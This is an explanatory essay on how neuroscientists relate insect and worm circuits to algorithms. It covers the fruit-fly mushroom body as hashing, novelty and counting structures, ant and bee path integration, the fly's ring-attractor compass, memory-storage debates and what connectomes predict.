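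These results support the claim that the circuit's steps preserve similarity, but they don't show that a fly searches for anything. A search engine has to return particular stored pictures, and to do so quickly it must put similar items in the same bin. In *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing*, Sharma and Navlakha (2018) call the original fly method unusable in practice because it had no way of doing this. A version of the method produced about 860,000 different codes for one collection of a million images, so most bins would have held a single picture. Sharma and Navlakha added a second, shorter code to solve the problem. A fly doesn't need one if it never retrieves a list of earlier smells and only has to respond to a new smell as it learned to respond to similar ones.

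### A filter for familiar smells

The output neurons that receive the tags have different functions. In 2017 Daisuke Hattori and colleagues found that one of them, MBON-α′3, responds strongly to a new odour and less each time the odour returns. In *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018) interpreted this neuron's connections as a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is new without storing the items themselves.

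A Bloom filter is a row of bits, which all start at 1 in the version they describe. Several hash functions turn an item into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 0. If any of an item's positions still holds a 1, the item must be new. In their example, zinfandel sets positions 1, 8 and 12 to 0, and pinot noir does the same to 3, 6 and 14. The filter then wrongly reports chardonnay as familiar, because its positions, 1, 3 and 6, are already 0. The filter never reports a familiar item as new.

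In the fly, the strengths of the connections from Kenyon cells to MBON-α′3 take the place of the bits. About 350 Kenyon cells connect to this neuron, of which about 20 are active for any one odour. After each smell, the strength *w* of every connection changes by a simple rule:

- if its Kenyon cell was active, *w* becomes *w* × δ, where δ is less than 1;
- if its Kenyon cell was inactive, *w* becomes *w* + ε, where ε is small.

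The novelty of an odour is the average strength of its active connections. Suppose δ and ε are both 0, and the toy fly has smelled only banana. The connections from banana's three cells are now 0 and the rest are still 1. Banana's novelty is 0, vinegar's is 1, and pear's is 1/3 because one of its three cells is unused. An ordinary Bloom filter would probably have classed pear as simply new. With a positive ε, the connections slowly recover, so an odour the fly hasn't smelled for a long time becomes novel again.

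This account predicted that a second odour should seem less novel the more its tag overlaps with the first odour's, which Hattori and colleagues had not analysed. Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues checked this against Hattori's recordings, using simulated tags because nobody had recorded the real ones. The correlation between overlap and the neuron's response was −0.94, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But there were only a few pairs of odours, and the difference between the two odours' receptor responses predicted the neuron's response almost as well, with a correlation of 0.91. The data therefore show that novelty depends on similarity, but they hardly test whether the tags and the filter are the reason.

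The fly's version also lacks much of what defines a Bloom filter, since it gives graded answers, treats similar items alike and loses its record of items over time. When Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues compared filters on odours and images, an ordinary Bloom filter's answers had almost no correlation with how different an item was from the earlier ones, because its hash functions send similar items to unrelated positions. In the Salk Institute's *To detect new odors, fruit fly brains improve on a well-known computer algorithm* (2018), Navlakha nevertheless called the result "one of the first data structures discovered in the brain".

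Novelty signals may also arise earlier in the pathway. *Novelty detection in early olfactory processing of the honey bee, Apis mellifera* (2022) describes them in the bee's antennal lobe, which contains the glomeruli. They might come from a separate mechanism there, or the mushroom body might send them back. If flies have similar signals, part of the novelty response attributed to the filter could already be present in its input.

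### Counting one, two, three, many

*A neural theory for counting memories* (Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha, 2022) proposed that the same connections estimate *how often* the fly has met an odour. It compared them to a count sketch, which websites can use to estimate view counts for a huge number of videos.

A count sketch is a table of counters, *C*, with *k* rows, and each row has its own hash function. To record an item *x*, the program applies each row's hash function *hᵢ* to choose one counter in that row, and adds 1 to it. To estimate how often *x* has appeared, it averages the same *k* counters:

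f̂(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *C*[*i*, *hᵢ*(*x*)]

Collisions can make the estimate too high. An item that has never appeared gets an estimate of 1/3 if it shares one of its three counters with an item that has appeared once.

The neural version replaces the table with a single row of connections. All strengths start at 0, and each time an odour arrives, the connections from its *k* active cells increase by 1. If *zᵢ* is 1 for an active cell and 0 for an inactive one, the output neuron's estimate is

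f̂(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *wᵢzᵢ*

After the toy fly has smelled banana twice, the estimate for banana is 2. For pear it is (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.3, although the fly has never smelled pear.

Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha thought this version unrealistic in some ways. Most neurons that track familiarity respond less to familiar things, and an animal gains little by distinguishing 47 encounters from 48. They therefore proposed a "1-2-3-many" sketch, in which all strengths start at 1 and each encounter multiplies the active ones by a constant, *e*^(−β). The response to an odour is 1 at the first encounter, *e*^(−β) at the second and *e*^(−2β) at the third. Later responses are too small for the differences between them to matter.

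To test this, they reanalysed Hattori's recordings of MBON-α′3 from 72 cells in 59 flies, each of which had smelled one odour ten times. The median responses to the second, third, fourth and fifth presentations were 0.413, 0.193, 0.098 and 0.048 of the first response. Multiplying repeatedly by 0.44 gives 0.44, 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04, so the proposed rule fits closely. The first three responses each differed significantly from all the others, but the fourth did not differ significantly from the fifth or sixth.

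The evidence for multiplicative weakening is good, but the evidence for four categories is less convincing, because a steady decline has no natural break after the third encounter. The difference between the fourth and fifth responses was not significant (*p* = 0.053, with a threshold of 0.01), but it might well have been with more cells. Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha also measured how well a simple threshold could separate pairs of responses, which depends less on the number of cells. Separation was good for the first three and considerably worse after that, but it declined gradually.

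A fly would also struggle to read a count from this neuron. Suppose the toy fly has smelled banana twice, and each encounter multiplied the connections by 0.44. Two of pear's connections are now at about 0.19 and the third is still at 1, so the response to pear is about 0.46. The response to banana at its second encounter was 0.44, so a downstream neuron could hardly distinguish a first encounter with pear from a second encounter with banana. Dasgupta, Hattori and Navlakha partly accept this, and say that when odours shade into one another the output measures how much the fly has smelled in the neighbourhood of an odour, which is useful but isn't a count of one to three.

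They suggested several experiments to test their predictions. Animals should behave differently towards things they have met once, twice, three times and many times. Because dopamine triggers the change in the connections, an odour that arrives without dopamine should produce a response without adding to the count. Later research has mostly examined the wiring rather than these predictions.

### How random the wiring is

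The hashing account assumed that each Kenyon cell receives a random selection of inputs. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) checked this with electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. They identified 7,102 inputs to 1,356 Kenyon cells, about 62% of the inputs on one side of the brain. Input types that respond mainly to food odours converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than they would by chance.

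Most of this pattern arises because the endings of these food-related neurons lie close together, in regions where certain kinds of Kenyon cell have their branches. When Zheng and colleagues simulated a brain in which each Kenyon cell branch connected at random to one of the five nearest endings, they got nearly the same convergence. The 2013 study was too small to detect the pattern, which disappeared when Zheng and colleagues cut their own data down to that study's size.

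Ellis, Bervoets and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body*, compared three species of fly. They concluded that in all three the inputs combine at random, except that some types connect to more Kenyon cells than others. They again traced 200 cells per sample, probably too few to detect the convergence that Zheng and colleagues found. More interestingly, the types that connect most differ between species. In two species that eat many kinds of fermenting food, they detect such food, but in *Drosophila sechellia*, which specialises in the toxic noni fruit, they detect noni. One of the two generalists is *sechellia*'s closest relative, so the difference seems to follow diet rather than ancestry.

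The Kenyon cells that receive visual signals are wired similarly. According to *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2024), they sample their inputs at random, but from a small and apparently fixed set. Only 469 of 7,851 visual projection neurons in one fly's brain reach them, directly or indirectly.

These departures from randomness did not improve the hashing algorithm in Senge's tests. Senge replaced the algorithm's random connections with those measured in four flies, and compared them with rewired versions in which every input type and every Kenyon cell kept its number of connections. The measured wiring did slightly worse, by a median of 1.6%. On odours the deficit was between 0.7% and 3.1%, and in the most thoroughly tested fly it disappeared under some ways of filling in missing odour measurements. Giving every input type the same number of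 Kenyon cells improved retrieval by about 4% to 6%. Senge also tried a graded version of the Bloom filter. After storing 3,000 odour mixtures, it scored about 0.56 at recognising new ones, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the measured wiring again gave no advantage.

In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) got a similar result from a different task. A model of the mushroom body learned whether each of 60 odours was good or bad. Liu tested it under 200 combinations of settings that a wiring diagram doesn't supply, such as how quickly connections change. Rewiring the inputs to the Kenyon cells made no clear difference in 99% of these combinations, but the separation between the dopamine neurons for reward and those for punishment clearly helped.

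For these tasks, knowing roughly how many inputs each Kenyon cell has and how many cells stay active is almost as useful as having the full list of connections. This supports the idea that the algorithm captures what matters about this layer. But the algorithm doesn't explain why food-related types have more connections, or why noni-related types do in *sechellia*. Zheng and colleagues found that the real wiring made odours harder to tell apart in a simulation, unless all the activity came through the favoured types. They suggest that a fly may benefit from finer discrimination among the smells that matter most to it.

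Liu's results for the next layer show how much a wiring diagram can leave open. The model did better with the measured connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons than with shuffled ones when Liu could choose the settings freely, but worse when the settings had to agree with other data. The difference depended on which kind of Kenyon cell was most active. At the proportion of activity that brain imaging suggests, the model with the measured wiring could not learn at all. Liu attributes this failure to the model rather than the fly.

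### What the names explain

The hashing account came before the complete wiring maps. It used recordings of how many cells fire, experiments on how flies learn, and a concept from computer science, as well as what was then known of the wiring. This fits Benson-Tilsen's argument that investigators need the concept before they can recognise it in low-level data.

But neuroscientists already had a related concept. Zheng and colleagues point out that many brain regions have this arrangement, in which a small set of inputs spreads to a much larger set of sparsely active cells, and that its name comes from Marr's theory of the cerebellum. Theorists had argued that it makes patterns easier to tell apart. The hashing account adds an emphasis on keeping similar patterns similar, because what a fly learns about one odour should carry over to others like it. In Marr's terms, this addresses what the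 circuit computes and why, so the account is more than a new name for known anatomy.

The names for the next stage explain less. *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems* (Suen and Navlakha, 2022) compares the same connections to the rule computers use to share the internet's capacity. A computer increases its sending rate by a fixed amount when data get through and cuts it by a fixed proportion when data are lost. Similarly, an unused connection to MBON-α′3 gains a little strength and an active one loses a proportion of its strength. The arithmetic matches, but the internet rule exists to divide a limited resource fairly among users, and it isn't obvious what the fly's connections would be sharing.

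The same rule for changing connections can therefore be part of a novelty filter, a counter or a traffic controller. These descriptions don't all contradict one another, since a neuron that responds less with each encounter carries some information about both novelty and frequency. To choose between them, researchers would have to find out what the rest of the brain does with the neuron's output. For instance, if flies always behave the same way after two encounters as after three, "novelty filter" would be a better description than "counter".

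The hashing account also predicts that odours with similar receptor responses should have similar tags, which researchers can test more directly. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships in natural sources* compared responses at successive stages of the circuit. A random network should largely preserve the relationships among odours at the receptors. The mushroom body's responses instead had a structure of their own, which was the same from fly to fly and reflected how odours are related in natural sources. If that holds up, the 2017 account is wrong about which odours the circuit treats as similar. Its defenders could reply that computer scientists also have hashing methods that learn from data which items to group together. But if "hashing" covers both a random projection and one fitted to the fly's environment, researchers can no longer predict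 from the name which tags will overlap and would have to find out from recordings.

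## Insects finding their way home: from the information an animal must store to the circuit that holds it

Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha began with a smell circuit that others had already described and recognised an algorithm in it. Research on insect navigation largely proceeded in the opposite order. Researchers worked out from behaviour what an insect has to remember long before anyone found neurons that might store it.

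### A running total of every step

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* searches for food along a winding path, sometimes covering more than a kilometre in an hour. When it finds food, it bites off a piece and heads straight for its nest. Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, describes how Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan tested what guides it. They caught ants that were about to leave the food and released them in unfamiliar territory, where the ants can't have been following familiar landmarks. The ants ran in the compass direction that would have taken them from the food to the nest, then stopped and began to search a metre or two past the point where the nest should have been.

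Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north. The nest is now √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, on a bearing of 217° clockwise from north, or roughly south-west. If someone carries the ant 100 metres east before it sets off for home, it will run the same 50 metres on the same bearing and start searching 100 metres east of the nest.

An ant can find its way home by storing just two numbers, such as its distances east and north of the nest, as long as it adds each new movement to them. It doesn't need to remember its route, because the direction and distance home from a given spot are the same whatever path it took there. Sailors call this method dead reckoning, and biologists call it path integration. Gallistel (2020) explains in *The physical basis of memory* that the ant measures distance by counting its steps and gets its direction from the sun, allowing for the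 time of day.

The behaviour therefore shows what the ant computes, which is Marr's top level. It doesn't show what in the brain holds the total, or in what format, since a distance and a bearing would contain the same information.

### The argument against synapses

Most neuroscientists think that animals learn by changing the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. In their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*, Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King used path integration to argue that this can't be the whole story. Their argument, together with the details Gallistel gives elsewhere, runs as follows:

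1. An ant has to carry its total forward in time and keep adding to it.
2. It therefore needs a memory that its brain can write to, read from and use in calculations, like a variable in a computer program. Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, add that such a memory keeps storage separate from processing and returns information unaltered.
3. A synapse's strength can't serve as a record, because too many things affect it. When a dog learns that a sound predicts food, the strength of the association depends on the delay, the loudness, the taste of the food and the number of repetitions. Different combinations can produce the same strength, so nothing can work back from the strength to any one of them.
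4. Even if the strength did record a single fact, the receiving neuron couldn't read it. What reaches that neuron is the strength multiplied by the incoming signal, and a result of 6 could mean 2 × 3 or 3 × 2.
5. The other familiar proposal is to keep a signal circulating round a loop of neurons, but small errors would ruin it. If the signal goes round ten times a second and loses 1% each time, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, remains after ten seconds. If it gains 1% each time, it grows to 2.7 times its original size.

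They conclude that brains must contain a kind of memory that neuroscientists have not yet found. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Most Neuroscientists Are Wrong About the Brain*, Gallistel says he has repeatedly asked roomfuls of colleagues whether the brain stores information by changing synapses. When they all say yes, he asks how the brain would store a number that way.

The first two premises are strong, at least if "memory" means anything that does this job. The third is weaker because it relies on how animals learn associations. A different learning rule could make a synapse depend mainly on one quantity. The fly's novelty circuit, for example, roughly records how often the fly has met an odour.

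The fourth premise fails if the incoming signal is always the same. Suppose one neuron represents a feeding site and always fires at the same rate when the insect recalls that site. If the neuron's connections to two other cells have strengths of 30 and 40, those cells receive signals in the ratio 30 to 40, and the circuit can use these signals without measuring any synapse separately. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a critical review of the book, also accuses Gallistel and King of attacking a straw man, since most cognitive neuroscientists already accept that brains represent facts about the world.

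Gallistel's preferred alternative is a molecule inside the neuron, such as RNA. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, so each unit can carry two bits, and eleven units could distinguish about four million values. He estimates that writing the ant's position in RNA would use fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, while a single nerve impulse uses about 100 million.

His estimates of speed are more of a problem. He thinks a cell could build a string long enough to store one of the ant's numbers in about a fifth of a second. But he also estimates that the ant takes a million steps an hour, or about 280 a second, so it would take nearly 60 steps while the cell built one string. The cell would have to update the total less often than every step or work on many strings at once. Nobody has shown how a neuron would add two such strings and use the result to steer.

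### A memory made of switches

In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, Mole (2014) answers the fifth premise with a simulated network built by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues. It has 36 groups of 100 memory cells, one group for every ten degrees of the compass. As the ant moves, the group for its current direction receives signals at a rate that depends on the ant's speed. Each signal has a 5% chance of activating any given cell in the group, and cells stay on once activated. The number of active cells therefore indicates how far the ant has gone in that direction. Another set of cells combines the 36 counts to find the overall direction.

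The network has 5,151 neurons, a plausible number for an ant. An earlier model that Gallistel and King criticised needed more than two billion connections in just one of its parts. When Bernardet and colleagues gave their network the recorded paths of real ants, it found the way back to the start with an error of about 20°, similar to the ants' own.

Real neurons are known to keep firing by themselves for tens of seconds at most, so Mole has to add loops to preserve the pattern for longer. These loops avoid gradual decay because each cell is either on or off. A slightly weakened signal can still exceed the threshold for switching the next cell fully on, just as a slightly low voltage in a computer still counts as a 1.

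Mole describes the count as proportional to distance, but that is true only at first, because fewer and fewer cells are left to switch on. After ten signals about 40 of the 100 are on, and after twenty only about 64. Tracking a longer journey would take more cells and a smaller chance of each one switching on. The network also finds only the direction home, although its counts contain some information about distance. Still, Mole needs to show only that familiar kinds of neuron could do the job, and the model makes that believable. He accepts that the model contains something like a read-write memory, so Gallistel and King seem to be right about what the ant needs but wrong that known neural mechanisms can't supply it.

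### A ring of neurons that holds one direction

An insect also has to know which way it is facing. In the 1990s, theorists proposed a circuit for this called a ring attractor. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* credits the idea to William Skaggs and colleagues and to Kechen Zhang, who were trying to explain mammalian cells that fire when the head points in a particular direction.

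In a simple model, sixteen neurons form a ring, each representing a direction 22.5° from the next. Every neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits the rest through other cells. A cluster of active neurons therefore sustains its own activity and suppresses activity elsewhere, so only one "bump" of activity can persist, but it can be anywhere on the ring. When the animal turns, a second set of neurons excites the cells on one side of the bump, which shifts it in that direction.

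The ring stores an angle as the position of a bump of activity, not as its strength. If the bump weakens a little, it causes less inhibition and so recovers its normal height, which avoids the decay in Gallistel and King's loop. The bump can still drift, because nothing in the ring marks its correct position.

Seelig and Jayaraman's *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015) gave the first clear view of such a bump in an insect. They held a fruit fly's head still while it walked on a ball floating on air, inside a curved screen whose picture turned as the fly turned. They filmed a group of neurons containing a protein that glows when the cells are active. The branches of these neurons fill the wedges of a doughnut-shaped structure in the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain.

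With one bright stripe on the screen, a single bump, about 82° wide, moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. Seelig and Jayaraman then tried a more complicated scene to test whether the neurons were simply mapping the picture. A map would have become wider and more complicated too, but there was still one bump, about 85° wide. Two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced one bump. When a single stripe jumped to a new place, the bump generally followed it. In darkness the bump followed the fly's own turning, with errors that built up over time, and when the fly stood still, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

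The position of the bump for a given heading differed between flies, and occasionally between trials with the same fly. So no wedge permanently means "north", and even with a perfect wiring diagram, an investigator couldn't tell which way a fly with a bump in wedge five was facing.

The recordings agreed with the theory, but the neurons might have been reflecting a direction stored in another circuit. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by making the same neurons sensitive to light and using a laser to create an artificial bump. The original bump faded away. After the laser was turned off, the new bump settled at a normal height and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. If the circuit only chose one winner among unconnected directions, the bump should sometimes have vanished and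 reappeared far away.

Kim and colleagues also used the laser to test two versions of the ring. In the first, excitation reaches only close neighbours. In the second, each neuron's influence changes smoothly all the way round, so moving the bump farther should take more laser power. They found no significant difference between the power needed to make the bump jump by 90° and by 180°, which favours the first version.

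Gallistel argues that firing neurons are like the lights in a phone's screen, which show the results of calculations but don't store anything. Lighting up part of a screen wouldn't change what the phone remembers, but in this experiment, creating a bump did change the direction the fly's network held. The activity was therefore at least part of the memory over several seconds, though that is much shorter than an ant's hour-long journey.

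*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) identified the neurons that move the bump. They signal how fast the fly is turning, and their offset connections back to the ring carry that signal to one side of the active cells. The neurons' shapes had suggested this mechanism, and recordings of their activity supported it.

### From a compass to a displacement total

To get home, an ant needs a running total of its journey as well as a compass. Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, proposed how the central complex could also keep this total. They placed electrodes in the brains of nocturnal rainforest bees and found some neurons that respond to the compass pattern of polarised light in the sky and others that respond to the bee's speed, which it judges by how quickly the scene moves past. The two kinds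 converge in the central complex, where electron microscope images showed cells that might add up the signals.

In their model, eight sets of memory cells stand for directions 45° apart, and each records how far the bee has travelled along its own direction. If a bee moves a distance *d* on a bearing θ, the cell for bearing φ gains *d* cos(θ − φ). Here are the totals for the journey of 30 metres east and 40 metres north:

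| Cell's direction | From 30 m east | From 40 m north | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| North-east | 21.2 | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| East | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| South-east | 21.2 | −28.3 | −7.1 |
| South | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| South-west | −21.2 | −28.3 | −49.5 |
| West | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| North-west | −21.2 | 28.3 | 7.1 |

The totals follow a wave with a height of 50 and a peak at 37°, so the pattern contains both the distance and the direction from the nest. The way home is the opposite direction, 217°. This format makes addition easy, because each cell adds its own numbers without needing to know what the others hold. (Firing rates can't be negative, so a real circuit would have to measure changes from a starting level.)

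*A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* gives the rule for updating a memory cell in this kind of model. If *s* is the speed signal and *c* is the signal from the compass cell for that direction, the stored value *M* changes at each moment to

*M* + *r*(*s* − *c* − *k*)

where *r* sets how fast the memory accumulates and *k* is a constant loss. Subtracting *c* means that the cells for the opposite direction gain most, so the pattern points towards home.

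*A dynamical system approach to modeling neural network activity in Drosophila orientation* (Ismail and Ambrosio, 2026) reviews evidence that flies add directions in this wave format. This addition lets a fly keep track of its movement even when it isn't travelling in the direction it faces, such as when it walks sideways.

The evidence for the total is still much weaker than the evidence for the compass. Researchers have watched the compass bump and moved it, whereas Stone and colleagues found cells in the right place and showed in a simulation what those cells could do. The equation also doesn't explain how a cell keeps *M*. The program stores it as a number, but the insect could use continuous firing, altered synapses or molecules. The model therefore gives a data structure and an algorithm for updating it but leaves Gallistel's question about the physical memory open.

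### What the wiring added

By the time Brad Hulse and colleagues published their detailed connectome of the fly's central complex in 2021, researchers already knew that flies have a compass, had a theory of how it worked and had tested it with lasers. Earlier anatomists had drawn the main cell types but had not mapped every connection. According to Scientific American's *Mapping the Brain to Understand the Mind*, the new map revealed more types of neuron and showed how their connections could carry out the calculations a fly needs. The map therefore helped most with the later stages of navigation, whose mechanism researchers understood less well.

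Theorists could also compare their predictions with the map. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculated the best pattern of input for turning a simulated compass of 25 neurons. This pattern closely matched the fly's anatomy, in which two sets of neurons push the bump in opposite directions and balance each other when the fly isn't turning.

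But the wiring didn't determine how the circuit behaves. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* derived a circuit from the fly's anatomy, but simulating it still required synaptic strengths. The researchers found these by searching for values that would make the circuit work as a ring attractor. This showed that the anatomy can support a compass, but the researchers had assumed that the circuit was one.

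*Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compared four compass models based on the connectome, using 750 workable sets of parameters for each. When a visual landmark moves by 180°, a fly's bump should jump to the new position at least 80% of the time. With most of the parameter sets, the bump never jumped in 100 trials, so recordings of the bump's behaviour excluded many possibilities that the wiring allowed. Among the sets that did produce jumps, three of the models had similar jump rates, so this test couldn't show which of the three was right.

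Knowing what data structure a bee needs has helped researchers decide which neurons to look for. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) showed in simulation how a bee could store its total at a flower, recall it days later and combine it with its current total to find a shortcut. The circuit needs a way to move totals in and out of long-term memory. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* describes 15 to 20 neurons on each side of the brain with a shape suited to this, about two for each column of the path integration circuit. Nobody knows what they do. If they do store totals, each should connect with particular columns, which a more detailed wiring map could confirm or rule out. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024) suggests that the number of these neurons may also limit how many places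 a bumblebee can remember this way.

### Abilities without an obvious variable

Mitchell (2026), in *Reverse engineering neural circuits; success stories from computational neuroscience*, asked the neuroscientist Timothy Behrens why research on the fly's compass had gone so well. Behrens answered that the problem involves few dimensions, and that it is so basic and important that evolution may have built the solution into the wiring. Both suspect that much more of the brain is like this than most people think, and Behrens suggests that animals could combine such built-in structures to represent complicated tasks.

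Heading is also convenient to study because researchers can measure a fly's true heading at every moment and plot the brain's activity against it. Someone studying how people understand a joke has no comparable quantity to plot, and might not recognise the right one in a recording. Green, who had never heard of hash tables, was in a similar position with the computer's memory. Success with the compass is therefore good evidence that researchers can find a circuit for a variable they have already identified, but it is little evidence that wiring can reveal the variable in the first place.

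Head direction is harder to study in larger brains. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) notes that the activity of mammals' head-direction cells moves through a ring-shaped set of states, but that researchers have not been able to measure the connections between those cells. The fly's ring is also unusually easy to see, because its neurons are laid out in a circle in the same order as the directions they represent. A ring attractor needs only the right pattern of connections, so its neurons don't have to be arranged in a circle.

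It is also uncertain how much of the compass is inherited. *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models* describes a simulated ring that learned its connections from experience. The simulated ring reproduced the artificial-bump experiment, but only with stimulation stronger and wider than ordinary visual input. The laser results therefore support the proposed ring dynamics but do not show whether evolution or learning set the compass's connection strengths.

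### Where lasting memories are stored

An ant's running total needs to last only as long as its journey, but bees can remember the location of food for days. Researchers disagree about what holds such lasting memories, and the answer affects how much of what an animal has learned would appear in a connectome. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) reviews three main proposals for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain.

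The standard proposal is that a pattern of synaptic strengths stores the memory. The most detailed example is odour learning in the fly's mushroom body. A connectome that doesn't record synaptic strengths would miss such memories. Mace and colleagues think the link between synapses and learned behaviour is well established, but that nobody has proved the stronger claim that synapses are the main or only place where memories are stored.

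Gallistel's molecular proposal has some experimental support. In *The Coding Question* (2017), he discusses recordings from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, in which experimenters repeatedly gave a cell two artificial signals separated by a fixed interval. The cell learned the interval, and the results suggest that both the timer and the record of the interval are inside the cell. This is better evidence for Gallistel than the ant is, because it concerns a stored quantity that experimenters had traced to a single kind of cell. But it doesn't show that the cell stores the interval in RNA, or that the cell could add to the stored interval as an ant adds to its stored displacement.

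Other evidence comes from memories that survive damage to synapses. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues trained mice to fear a place and then stopped the relevant synapses from strengthening. The mice seemed to have forgotten, but the fear returned when the researchers artificially activated neurons that had been active during training. Some insects keep memories through metamorphosis, and some flatworms keep them after regrowing their heads. In sea slugs and worms, researchers have apparently transferred memories between animals, possibly through RNA, but these memories were very simple.

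The third proposal in the review could also explain the mouse result. The memory might consist of *which* neurons connect to each other, not how strongly they connect. It could then survive the loss of strength, and a connectome would contain it. In 2025, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues labelled neurons that had been active while mice learned, examined them with electron microscopes, and found that the structure of their connections had changed with experience. Mace and colleagues think such findings don't yet favour one proposal over the others, since connections could change alongside synaptic strengths or molecules inside the cells.

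They doubt that all memories have to be stored the same way. Inheritance uses DNA because parents and offspring need the same format, but two memory systems in one brain don't. A bee could hold its heading in a bump of activity, its current total in a longer-lasting state of the same circuit, and the location of a flower in its synapses. A connectome would then capture only some of what the bee knows, and Gallistel could be right about some memories and wrong about others.

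### From neural hardware to a language of thought

Gallistel and King reason from behaviour to the hardware a brain must contain. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reasons in the opposite direction in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, an essay that has circulated since early 2025. The language of thought hypothesis holds that at least some thinking uses internal representations built like sentences. Someone who thinks that the dog chased the cat would combine separate representations of *dog*, *chased* and *cat*, and could rearrange them to think that the cat chased the dog.

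In the classical version, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1975, these representations are digital symbols, and the brain processes them much as an ordinary computer processes code. Piccinini argues that such symbols need a suitable architecture to store and transform them. He puts architecture between Marr's algorithms and the physical hardware, where Marr's 1976 scheme had a level for mechanisms. Defenders of the classical version have often said that neuroscience concerns only how brains implement thought. Piccinini replies that neuroscience also reveals the architecture, and so which representations and algorithms are possible.

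He concludes that what researchers know about neurons rules out Fodor's version of the language of thought. He thinks the evidence supports a narrower version, in which some human brain activity reflects part of the structure of natural language, but neurons encode that structure without digital symbols and process it in their ordinary way. He attributes to Gallistel and King the view that many species, including insects, have a language of thought, and he considers that view much harder to justify.

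The compass favours Piccinini because it shows how a brain can represent a fact and calculate with it without a string of symbols. But a ring can hold only one angle at a time, and it has nothing like the grammar that distinguishes the dog chasing the cat from the cat chasing the dog. His conclusion also depends partly on the dispute about memory. RNA is a digital code, so if researchers found neurons using it to store and combine facts, he would lose one of his main reasons for ruling out the classical version.

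## Worm, fly and crab: what complete wiring diagrams predict

Researchers had already worked out that an insect must keep track of its heading when they found the fly's compass. Advocates of mapping hope that complete wiring diagrams will also help where nobody yet knows what to look for. Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist whose group has mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, made this case to the physicist Sean Carroll in *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*. He thinks it is safer to form a hypothesis from real data than to start with a guess and check whether an animal fits it. He compares connectomes to telescopes, which astronomers needed no matter how many theories they had.

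Sebastian Seung makes a bolder claim in his book *Connectome*, excerpted in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. His slogan is "You are your connectome", although he adds that a simulation would also need a model of how each type of neuron behaves. A radio has only a few kinds of part, so its wiring diagram determines much of what it does. Seung expects the same of human brains, because they have far fewer types of neuron than neurons. But the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 100 types among its 300 or so neurons, and most types consist of just one neuron and its twin on the other side of the body. Seung calls his slogan a "terrible approximation" for the worm. If he is right, wiring should predict less about worms than about flies, which have many neurons of the same type.

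Both men accept that wiring alone is not enough. Lichtman says that a wiring diagram shows where information could flow, but not how it flows. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, an analysis of the worm's connections, describes wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient. The two men disagree about how much researchers have to add to the wiring before their predictions come true.

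### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, after working with electron microscopes for about ten years. Sceptics often point out that people still don't understand the worm. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the diagram predicts the spread of signals. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. In 113 of these worms, they aimed a laser at one neuron at a time for up to half a second and recorded which other neurons in the head responded over the next 30 seconds.

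They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The wiring predicted some of these effects. Directly connected pairs were more likely to pass on a signal than pairs connected only through other neurons, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps increased. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs had no effect on each other, according to an equally strict test.

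Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They set each connection's strength from its number of synapses, estimated its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs predicted to have large responses did tend to have larger ones, but the predicted sizes were poor. The simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than predicting the average response for every pair. Randi and colleagues then chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor, so wrong guesses about strengths and signs are unlikely to be the only problem.

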